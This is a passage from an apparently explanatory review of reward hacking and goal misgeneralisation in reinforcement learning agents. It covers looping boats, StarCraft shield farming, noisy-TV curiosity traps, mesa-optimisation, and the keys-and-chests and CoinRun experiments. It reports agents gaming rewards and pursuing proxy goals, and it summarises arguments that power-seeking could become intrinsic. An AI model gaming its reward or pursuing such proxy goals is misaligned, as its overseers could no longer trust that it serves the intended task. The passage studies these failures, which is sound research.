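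OpenAI proposed three other remedies: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on whole episodes, and training on many racing games so that the agent infers that the aim is usually to finish the race. It didn't report testing any of them on this game. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been laid out differently or the track had lacked a lagoon. A reward that seems safe when tested on one course may therefore not be safe on another.

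The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark in which a separate agent controls each unit of a small army, has a close parallel to reappearing targets. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy hit points or shields, but the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to leave Protoss units alive, wait for their shields to recover and attack again.

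Suppose an enemy unit has 100 hit points and a shield of 50. Killing it at once yields 150 points of damage. Each shield recovery makes up to 50 more available, so three full recoveries double the agents' reward from that enemy. The designers patched this exploit. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, described a different problem in the first experiments without reward shaping. Without the intermediate reward, the agents had no incentive to wait for shields, but they learned to run out of the area they controlled. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the agents were rewarded without learning to fight.

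In NetHack, a dungeon game, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them on the game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters as they appeared. Going deeper would also have earned points, but it was more dangerous.

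*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a reward for revealing new parts of the dungeon map. An agent can increase its score without limit on the first level, but it is rewarded only once for revealing each part of the map. The map is finite, so an agent that keeps earning this reward must eventually reach the last level. This removes the incentive to camp without penalising fighting. The agent doesn't learn to fetch the amulet from this reward, however, and as far as Matthews and colleagues know, no artificial agent has ever won the game.

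An agent can also stall at an early subgoal without looping. OpenAI's 2022 Video PreTraining project trained an agent on recordings of human *Minecraft* players and then rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent found that clicking a recipe and quickly closing the inventory made an item appear without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it, so the agent never had the crafting table it needed for the next tool.

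A version trained on only the first few minutes of human play didn't develop this habit. The researchers thought it had learned the basic steps of crafting more firmly. According to Dharna and colleagues, once an agent can reliably craft a real table and earn the later rewards, it no longer has a reason to use the glitch, because the glitch keeps it from making the next tools.

### Rewards learned from human judgements

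A natural response to the boat race is to let people judge the agent's behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the model's output. When the researchers stopped updating the reward model during training, the agent that played *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence indefinitely.

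In *Pong*, returning the ball is a good intermediate step, since a player who misses it loses the point. The model had apparently learned to value safe returns but not shots that win the point. To correct this, Christiano and colleagues kept asking for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, so that an observer could see the endless rally and prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method. Its agents first learned from demonstrations, then trained on a reward model fitted to people's choices between clips. With a learned reward like this, an agent could in principle get stuck on a useful intermediate step even if nobody had written a reward for that step and the agent hadn't discovered it as a subgoal.

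The player's route through the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* includes a ladder. A person comparing two clips would have good reason to prefer the one in which the player is climbing it. If the reward model learned from this preference that being on the ladder is good in itself, the agent would earn reward at every step by staying there. Marklund and colleagues analyse this confusion of reward with value. A reward model can also mistakenly give high scores to images unlike those in its training data, and an agent trained to maximise these scores will tend to find such images.

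Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on reward models that they had stopped updating, and found that the predicted reward could rise while the actual game score fell. Their remedy, as in *Pong*, was to keep collecting human judgements during training.

This helps only if people can see the problem in the clips. In the ladder example, a clip of one or two seconds would show a player on a ladder, but not that the player had been there for a minute. A person who noticed could start rejecting ladder clips, but the agent might then learn to avoid ladders altogether and never reach the key. Longer clips, or a reward model that is given a record of what the agent has already done, would let people approve of the first climb and reject the tenth.

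In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. It trained on the game score and bonuses for novelty, so its success doesn't show whether a reward model learned from short clips could keep an agent on a ladder.

### Curiosity and unpredictable screens

Novelty bonuses can also cause loops. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching observations that a learned model failed to predict. The bonus is meant to fade as the model learns, so that the agent moves on. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television slowed learning sharply, although some agents still reached the goal with enough training. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

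A simplified television shows why the bonus needn't fade. Suppose each press of the remote produces a white or a black screen with equal probability, which the model records as 1 or 0. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. In a corridor that always looks the same, the error falls to zero as the model learns. With γ = 0.99, pressing the remote forever has a discounted value of 0.25/0.01, or 25, however much experience the model has. The bonus persists because it measures prediction error, which remains even after the model has learned everything it can about the television.

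Peter Whidden met the same problem while training an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. His system stored shrunken copies of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. This worked well at first, and the agent quickly left its starting room. Once outside, it stayed in one part of the first town, where it could see animated water, flowers and people walking around. Whidden wrote that staying there "better satisfied" the objective than travelling to the next town.

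This bonus decays in the strict sense, because the agent earns it only once for each screen. But suppose the water and the flowers each have eight animation frames that change independently, and two people can each stand in any of 20 places. Together they can produce 8 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 25,600 different screens. The agent can then collect thousands of rewards by standing still, while walking to the next town involves danger and long stretches of similar scenery.

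Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for novelty, so that small changes in the animation no longer counted as a new screen. The agent then explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that an agent that observed only whether flowers were present, and not their exact pixels, wouldn't have had this problem, but it might find some other source of endless novelty in its new observations. A higher threshold can also make an agent miss small changes that matter a great deal, such as a missing key, which changes only a few pixels.

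Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov measured novelty differently in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A fixed network with random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error, which serves as the agent's reward, is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Since the first network always gives the same output for the same observation, a television with a limited number of channels eventually stops rewarding the agent, even if the channels appear in random order.

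The method greatly improved exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it also produced a new kind of repetition. Once the agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it kept returning to danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggested that such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

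Suppose the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen a state. After 100 moments above the skull and 10,000 on the safe floor, the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.01. After four times as much experience in the same proportions, they are 0.05 and 0.005. Both have halved, but the bonus above the skull is still ten times the bonus on the floor. Many systems, including this one, also rescale novelty bonuses during training to keep their overall size steady. Rescaling can cancel most of the decline, so the bonus for jumping over the skull stays about as large as before. The incentive to jump weakens if the agent gets good enough at the jump for it to become a common experience.

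Even a tiny bonus can also be the best reward available if the agent knows of no further reward in the game. In the doorway example, the fading bonus eventually stopped being worthwhile because the agent could earn more by finishing the task. Neural networks may also become worse at predicting a state after training on other states, which makes the old state look new again.

Exploration methods changed partly in response to such problems. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2021) describes Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of promising states. The agent returns to one of them and explores from there. An agent that has run out of rewards near the skull can resume from a distant room instead of waiting for the skull's bonus to decline. The archive still depends on how the system decides that two screens show the same place, and animated flowers could fill a badly designed archive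 as they filled Whidden's memory of past screens.

Unpredictable screens could also affect the discovery of subgoals. Relative novelty, the 2004 method that compares the novelty of states just after a moment with the novelty of those just before, chose a door only while the room behind it was unfamiliar. A television that keeps showing new pictures would instead look like a better subgoal as training goes on. If the agent has visited a corridor 100 times and then sees a picture for the first time, novelty rises from 0.1 to 1, a ratio of 10. After 10,000 visits to the corridor, another new picture gives a ratio of 100.

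An agent with this subgoal wouldn't necessarily loop, because the television gives no reward to a manager that maximises only the task reward. But as with the lamp in the key task, the manager has no incentive to avoid the television until it has found task reward elsewhere.

### Agents with managers and workers

None of the looping agents described so far discovered its own subgoals, so we can't use their behaviour to estimate how often a discovered subgoal traps an agent. The NetHack agent from Matthews and colleagues has a manager and a worker, but the researchers chose its rewards in advance. The worker can earn reward for revealing the map, going up a level, improving its armour, eating and gaining experience points, mostly by killing enemies. The manager decides how much each of these five rewards counts and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps.

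The worker trains as if its current mix of rewards would last for the rest of the episode. If the manager gives weight only to experience points, the worker therefore has an incentive to camp and kill weak monsters as they appear, like the competition agents. The time limit and the separation of rewards protect the agent from this incentive. The manager chooses a new mix after at most 128 steps, and only newly revealed parts of the map count towards its return, so more camping increases the manager's return only if a stronger character later explores further.

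Matthews and colleagues trained the agent for 40 billion steps in each of five runs. The agent revealed more of the map than a flat agent or an earlier hierarchical method, and it found the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch of the dungeon, about twice as often as the next best agent. To reach Sokoban, the player must go back up a staircase. The plain flat agent tended to keep going down, so if it walked past the entrance to another branch, the Gnomish Mines, it never went back.

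Matthews and colleagues define the reward for going up a level as minus the change in level. If going down is penalised as much as going up is rewarded, a round trip on the same staircase earns about zero, so an agent gains little by repeating it. In their experiments, the reward made agents more likely to find side branches. A researcher who counted every return to an earlier level as a loop would therefore flag some of the agent's most useful behaviour. The researcher also has to check whether the return led to a new part of the map.

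Success rates and average scores are even less informative. A hierarchical agent that fails in one episode out of ten might be going back and forth between two subgoals, pushing against a wall or exploring in the wrong place. To attribute the failures to a discovered subgoal, a researcher would need a record of the subgoal and rewards at each step, and evidence that the agent kept returning to the same states. The researcher would then remove that subgoal's pseudo-reward, continue training and see whether the loop disappears. If it does, the pseudo-reward was probably reinforcing the loop.

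### Physical robots

The bicycle and the game-playing agents existed only in software, but a hobbyist's small driving robot also learned to loop in the physical world. It steered using a single camera while a separate controller kept its speed constant. It first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could have continued forever given enough space. Its builder considered this unsurprising and correct for the problem as stated. The loop came from a reward that a person had written, and the robot had no discovered subgoals.

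Larger robotics projects often use rewards without any guarantee against loops. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simple, direct shaping rewards that can change the best policy. Whether these rewards give a robot an incentive to loop depends on the size of the bonus and how often the robot can collect it.

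Engineers also commonly train a policy in simulation before they run it on a robot. If a simulated robot starts circling, they can change the reward and train again, so a count of loops on finished robots would miss any that engineers had already removed. Training methods have also advanced since the soccer player that vibrated beside the ball. Researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to train a physical miniature humanoid with 20 joints to play one-on-one soccer. They first trained individual skills, such as getting up after a fall, and then combined them by having agents play against each other.

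Robots can also repeat themselves for reasons that don't arise in games. A slipping wheel or a delayed camera image could make a robot repeat the same turn even if its policy and rewards were sound. Replaying the recorded commands in an accurate simulator would help to identify the cause. If the simulated robot moves on where the real one repeats the turn, the hardware is a more likely cause than the reward.

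All the loops in the table below appear to have been rewarded, although for the *Pong* rally this depends on what the reward model had learned.

| Case | Source of the loop | Physical robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle circling its starting point | Hand-written reward for approaching the goal | No |
| Soccer player vibrating beside the ball | Hand-written reward for touching the ball | Probably not |
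| Boat circling in a lagoon | Game score used as the task reward | No |
| StarCraft units waiting for enemy shields | Hand-written reward for damage | No |
| NetHack agents camping on early levels | Game score used as the task reward | No |
| Endless rally in *Pong* | Reward model learned from human judgements | No |
| Changing channels on a television in a maze | Novelty bonus renewed by random images | No |
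| Watching water and flowers in *Pokémon Red* | Novelty bonus renewed by animation | No |
| Jumping over a skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Novelty bonus for rare states | No |
| Small robot driving in tight circles | Hand-written reward for driving | Yes |

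## Can a subgoal become a goal in its own right?

Each of the loops seen in games and robots apparently resulted from a reward. But an agent might also keep pursuing a subgoal that was never directly rewarded and is no longer useful. In the key task, it might still fetch the key after someone has removed the door. AI safety researchers mostly discuss this possibility for systems far more capable than a maze-solving agent. The most direct experimental evidence comes from a small video game with keys and chests.

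### Three meanings of "becoming a goal"

When people say that the key has become a goal, they may mean that the training signal rewards the agent for holding it, as a shaping bonus or a pseudo-reward does. Anyone who can read the code can check for such a reward.

They may instead mean that the agent keeps fetching the key after it has stopped being useful. This is a claim about behaviour, which a researcher can test by leaving the door open and seeing whether the agent still fetches the key.

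Or they may mean that the agent represents holding the key as an objective and plans how to achieve it. This is a claim about the agent's internal workings, which its actions alone rarely reveal.

An agent can be rewarded for a subgoal during training, keep pursuing it afterwards, or represent it internally, and any of these can be true without the others. A worker may have earned a pseudo-reward for fetching a key throughout training and never fetch it again because the manager no longer selects that subgoal. An agent may keep fetching keys out of habit, without representing any objective internally. A manager that outputs "key" as its current subgoal represents the key explicitly, but moves on once the worker has it. A represented subgoal becomes a goal in its own right only if the agent would keep pursuing it when it no longer served the task.

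### How training could entrench a means

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies much of the vocabulary for the claim about internal workings. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

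Training is an optimiser too, since it searches for network parameters that earn a high score. If the resulting network also runs a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and they call the objective it searches with its mesa-objective. For a network that plans perfectly, the relationship is

θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores best on the base objective O_base, which is normally the expected return. The policy maximises an objective of its own, called the mesa-objective O_mesa. Training scores only the policy's behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

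In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight behave identically, so they score the same. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection based only on behaviour doesn't use that information. The two agents would behave differently only if someone cut the wire between the button and the lamp.

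A worker isn't a mesa-optimiser just because it has its own pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward is part of the training signal, and the resulting network may contain only learned reactions.

One reason training might favour the means over the end, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that it saves computation. An agent that pursues open doors has to work out in each building that a locked door needs a key. If keys always help, training can instead produce an agent that pursues keys directly, which leaves more computation for finding good routes. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans an immediate dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The saving depends on a fairly stable link between the means and the end.

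The order in which abilities develop may also matter. Most training methods improve a network in small steps, and each step has to help given what the network can already do. Knowing that keys open doors is little use to an agent that can't yet reach a key. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suspect that a mesa-optimiser would first become good at pursuing proxies and might later pursue the real objective. If so, more training could correct the problem, provided that it included situations where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the real objective.

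In one of their hypothetical cases, a cleaning robot learns to maximise the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which works well in training because sweeping makes floors clean. After training, it finds that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again. No training signal rewards this loop, but it would score highly on the robot's own objective. Better planning would therefore make the looping worse, since the cause isn't poor memory or a wrong value estimate.

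*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a looser definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The policy needn't contain an explicit objective function. An endnote adds that if "consistently" is read strictly, only terminal goals would count, because the policy must pursue the outcome even when it isn't useful for anything else.

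Ngo and colleagues' main rule of thumb is that policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on many tasks could keep reinforcing resource acquisition. The correlation needn't be perfect. Suppose an agent trains in 100 buildings, 95 of which have locked doors. It could learn to collect keys everywhere except in the five buildings it recognises as open. In a new building with open doors, it would probably collect the keys. They leave open how far existing networks plan in this way, but expect such planning to become much more extensive.

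*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, calls this process intrinsification in its section on goal drift. For example, people first want money for what it buys, but buying things brings satisfaction, the brain comes to associate money with that satisfaction, and some people eventually want money for its own sake. Hendrycks and co-authors think something similar could happen to an AI system if certain conditions regularly coincide with its success, and they apply the same reasoning to power. They describe the section as the most speculative in their overview and note that goals can drift in this way only if the agent keeps adapting after its initial training.

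That condition also works against the key becoming a lasting goal, because an agent that is still learning from the task reward should lower its estimate of the key's value if someone welds the door shut. The key remains a goal only if something keeps reinforcing it or the agent stops learning from its failures. The analogy with money doesn't by itself show that either happens.

Unlearning a subgoal can still come too late. Ngo and colleagues cite an agent that kept training while in use. It had learned to chop down trees, and it chopped them all down before it learned to leave some standing so that new ones could grow.

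### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent can keep pursuing a means to its goal after that means has stopped being useful. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. An agent that acts incompetently in the new environment has failed in a different way, because its capabilities haven't carried over.

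One experiment used a maze game adapted to follow a proposal Matthew Barnett made in 2019. The agent picks up keys by walking onto them, and they go into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest with at least one key in its inventory, the chest opens and uses up a key. The agent is rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a training maze with, say, three keys and six chests, every key opens a chest, so an agent that collects all the keys it can find does well. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, only the first three keys are useful.

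The agent was a flat (non-hierarchical) feedforward neural network that chose actions from the pixels on the screen, with no memory of earlier screens. The paper's standard settings were 100,000 generated training levels, 200 million training steps and a discount factor of 0.999. The agent didn't train on the test mazes.

In those mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

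Sometimes the agent tried to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. It kept trying for the rest of the episode and left the remaining chests shut.

The evidence for over-collection is mostly qualitative. Langosco and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected or how often it ran out of time. They show that its average reward was much lower in the test mazes, but that comparison depends on how many chests it was possible to open in each kind of maze. Ngo and colleagues later wrote that most of the collected keys were no longer useful for opening chests, but with two keys for every chest, an agent that collects all the keys can use half of them.

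The training reward gave the agent almost no reason to learn when to stop. Surplus keys were rare or absent in training, and discounting penalised delay only slightly. With γ = 0.999, a 40-step detour before the last chest lowers that chest's discounted reward by about 4%. So even training on mazes with surplus keys might discourage the detour only weakly, unless the detour often made the agent run out of time.

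Over-collection isn't a loop by itself, because the agent can pick up each key only once and eventually has only chests left to pursue. Pursuing the keys in the inventory is closer to a loop, because the agent can never reach them and they never go away. If keys grew back, as the shields did in StarCraft, over-collection could continue indefinitely.

### Later versions and replications

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the game with fixed numbers of keys and chests. Most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish an agent that values only chests from one that also values keys for their own sake, since both end up opening chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests do distinguish them, because the agent that values keys makes long detours. Scores in the two kinds of level are also easier to compare because the agent can open at most three chests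 in either, provided it can reach everything.

Researchers have more often repeated another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, which used the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found the same. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding hazards. These results support goal misgeneralisation in general but are less informative about subgoals, because the agent confused the coin with its usual location, not with something it needed to get the coin.

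The remedy for the coin problem may also work for keys, though. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The equivalent for keys would be to include some training mazes with more keys than chests.

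Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a similar problem to the language model GPT-OSS-20B, prompting it to move through a grid one step at a time. The model received the whole grid as text. In one version, it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. Another version had the key but no door, so the key was useless. A third had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key, and the researchers compared this version with an identical grid without the key.

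| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

If the key had no effect on the model's choices, the model should have taken the route with the key about half the time. In the grid without a door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves went towards the key, although only about 3% of its moves were mistaken. The drop in success from 75.5% to 71.4% could easily be due to chance.

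The useless key therefore attracted the model but rarely kept it from reaching the goal. This case also differs from the keys-and-chests game because the researchers hadn't trained the model on mazes where keys were useful. It may have learned from ordinary text that keys in games are usually worth having.

### Why an instrumental goal should limit itself

There is a good argument that a genuine instrumental goal wouldn't produce this behaviour. An agent that wants the key only to open the door has reason to stop at one key, to drop the plan if the door is already open, and to avoid jamming the lock while fetching the key. If holding the key were its terminal goal, a jammed lock wouldn't matter. The purpose of an instrumental goal therefore limits how the agent pursues it, and nobody has to specify those limits separately.

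The same reasoning applies to several subgoals at once. If one worker fetches the key and another clears a path to the door, each has reason to stay out of the other's way, because both serve the same task. Some people therefore hope to build safer AI systems by giving them only instrumental goals. One objection is that these limits on a worker's behaviour protect only what the shared task requires, so a worker fetching a key for its own team has no such reason to leave one for anyone else.

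Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes an event's instrumental value, which depends on what happens afterwards, from its terminal value, which does not. Adding up instrumental values therefore counts the same good more than once. In the original key task with γ = 0.9, the values of the ten states from picking up the key to standing at the door add up to about 6.5, although the agent will receive a single reward of 1. An agent that received those values as rewards would have reason to linger. Marklund and colleagues analysed this conflation of reward and value.

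People often stop pursuing a subgoal once it no longer serves the original goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know it is gone. But it also describes how human minds track such goals as rather ad hoc. Some human "instrumental" goals probably began as useful strategies and became habits that no longer depend on the original reason.

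### A habit or a represented goal?

The keys-and-chests agent kept collecting keys even though its inventory on the screen showed how many it already had, so its goal of collecting keys was not a self-limiting instrumental goal. This doesn't refute the argument about instrumental goals, which applies to agents that keep track of why they want something. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce an agent that behaves competently without doing so.

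The results also don't show that the agent had acquired a new terminal goal. A simple habit of heading for a key if one is visible, and otherwise for a chest, would explain them. This habit would earn a high reward in training, and would make the agent go after every surplus key in the test mazes. It would also explain why the agent tried to reach the inventory display, which contains images of keys. An agent that understood the game and was planning to own as many keys as possible would have no reason to go there, because it already had those keys.

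Someone who thinks the agent represented a goal could reply that its understanding was poor, or that its goal was to reach anything that looked like a key, but this fits the goal to the mistakes after the fact. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. The experiment also doesn't show intrinsification as Hendrycks and co-authors describe it. The mazes changed, but the agent wasn't learning during the test, so its goals, if it had any, didn't drift.

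Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to separate goal-directed behaviour from mere reaction. Their method compares how well two kinds of explanation fit the agent's path. One kind assumes that the agent is heading for some goal, and the other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. In tests on artificial paths in a grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced the paths to the goal's old position. The probability was 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random.

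The method was not applied to the keys-and-chests agent. A positive result would have ruled out a very simple device like those in the grid, which could react only to the type of cell directly in front of them. It would not have ruled out the far more elaborate habits that a neural network can have when it reacts to the whole screen, including following a good route to the nearest key.

CoinRun also provides evidence against the idea that a single objective controls the whole agent. These agents have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value during training. The critic's value estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked straight through it all 114 times it reached the wall, moving past the position the critic valued most, which shows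 that the two parts had learned different proxies. Something similar may have happened in the keys-and-chests game, but the researchers didn't report this test for it.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the network. Arghal and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to extract information from the internal activity of their language model agent. The probes recovered the agent's plans several moves ahead and a coarse map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes found. A similar study of the keys-and-chests agent could look for a planned route to a surplus key. If altering that plan inside the network changed where the agent went, the case for a represented goal would be much stronger.

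### What explicit subgoals change

A separate manager would make part of this easier, because a researcher can read its current subgoal. If the subgoal is still "key" when the door is open, the researcher can delete or replace it, and the worker keeps its other skills.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that developers could build the search procedure by hand and directly train only the objective it uses. But a learned objective can still be wrong in situations that training didn't cover. Ngo and colleagues add that if an agent plans with a biased model of reward, improving its predictions about the world can make matters worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently.

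A worker may also pursue something other than what its subgoal is named for. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the effect and found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. Two workers trained on the same pseudo-reward for "key" could therefore pursue different things in a new building, even though the manager's record showed the same subgoal for both.

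An agent can also keep using a stored worker policy after it stops being useful, without having acquired anything that resembles a new goal. Suppose someone removes the key from the second room. The option for fetching it ends only when the agent holds the key, so the worker walks to where the key used to be and stays there. A time limit returns control to the manager, but if the manager's estimates no longer change, it chooses the same option again, and the agent loops without reward around a subgoal that has become impossible.

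Further learning would end this loop too. If the manager values the key option at 0.39 and its best alternative at 0.20, and each failure moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards zero, it switches after seven failures. However, the worker's policy remains stored, and it will fetch keys as competently as before if a later manager selects it, even in a building with no locked doors.

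## Do language models learn subgoals, and can training reward them for looping?

Most language model agents use a single network instead of a separate manager and worker. The network writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of that text is commands to a tool or an environment. In these agents, "subgoal" can refer to something in the model's writing, its internal activity or its training.

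Suppose a language model plays the key task by typing commands. Before it moves, it may write "get the key, then open the door". Anyone can read this plan, but the model might not follow it. A researcher can test that by editing the plan and checking whether the next commands change. Even if the model writes no plan, it may represent the key as its current aim in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers need probes and interventions inside the network to find that out. Training may also reward the model for picking up the key, whatever it writes or represents, and a loop can be rewarded only if training does this. A plan can still contribute to an unrewarded loop, for example if the model keeps going back to the plan's first line.

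### Subgoals inside a network that predicts actions

The most detailed evidence of learned subgoals in this type of network comes from small models that never processed language. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models on the behaviour of agents that had to visit coloured cells in a set order. Like language models, these models predicted the next item from everything before it, but the items were observations and actions.

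In one environment, the agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours and four walls. The subgoals are four pairs of colours, such as colour 0 followed by colour 1. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant has to walk to single colours by controlling its eight joints. The reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

The researchers first trained each model from scratch to predict an expert's next action. The data contained no rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. In the grid, the experts performed 16 tasks, each made up of three pairs of colours. The grid model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with six layers. The ant model had eight layers of a recurrent design. Both used vectors of only 256 numbers.

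Linear probes then predicted the expert's current subgoal from weighted sums of the grid model's activations. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for random guessing among the four pairs. Some errors are unavoidable because the first few moves towards two different colours can be identical. The probes' confidence increased as the expert's moves revealed where it was going.

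A probe shows that the information is present, but not that it influences the model's actions. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues changed the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. A controller replaces this vector e at one layer with

e + Ue

where U is a matrix. They trained one matrix for each subgoal, using the correct labels and leaving the original model unchanged. Switching on the right matrices in the right order then solved new tasks with a high success rate, especially when the controller acted near the middle layer. The grid test had 12 cells to visit, twice as many as in training. None of its transitions from one pair to the next had occurred in the training tasks, so the model couldn't succeed by replaying a sequence it had seen.

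So far, a person supplied the subgoals. The next step was a second network, the metacontroller, which had to discover them. During its training, it reads the whole recorded sequence, including the future, and proposes a short code z̃ₜ at each step. A switching unit outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the new code to use:

zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The metacontroller keeps its previous code when β is near 0 and switches to the new one when β is near 1. A decoder turns the current code into a controller matrix U. Training rewards predicting the expert's actions accurately and penalises codes that carry too much information.

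The switching unit learned, without labels marking these changes, to output values near 1 when the expert changed subgoal and near 0 in between. This is a learned termination rule, the kind that options need. The result depended on freezing the original model. When the researchers trained both networks together, most settings produced a single switch at the start, much like the option-critic's collapse into one option that never ends.

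Individual codes had a limited effect on which colour the ant reached. The researchers collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour and inserted them partway through new attempts. This raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition that never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

The last stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, adds a new policy that chooses codes without seeing the future. Each code stays active until the switching unit signals a change, and only the new policy learns. In the grid test, the new policy ideally makes six good choices instead of dozens of single moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the pretrained model initially succeeded about once in a million attempts, so it had almost no reward to learn from.

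Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while every alternative failed to learn within a million episodes. A version that had to choose a new code at every step started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve. This suggests that longer-lasting choices help with credit assignment as well as exploration. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues divided the success rate by the expert's rate of 0.7, so a score of 1 would mean matching the expert, not succeeding every time.

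These discovered subgoals have no pseudo-reward. The policy earns reward only for completing the task, so it gains nothing by reaching a colour repeatedly. It can't learn to prolong a code either, because the switching unit stays fixed. But the experiment is a poor test for loops. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode, so an agent that tried to go back and forth between two colours would fail immediately, and this would be counted the same as any other failure in the success rate.

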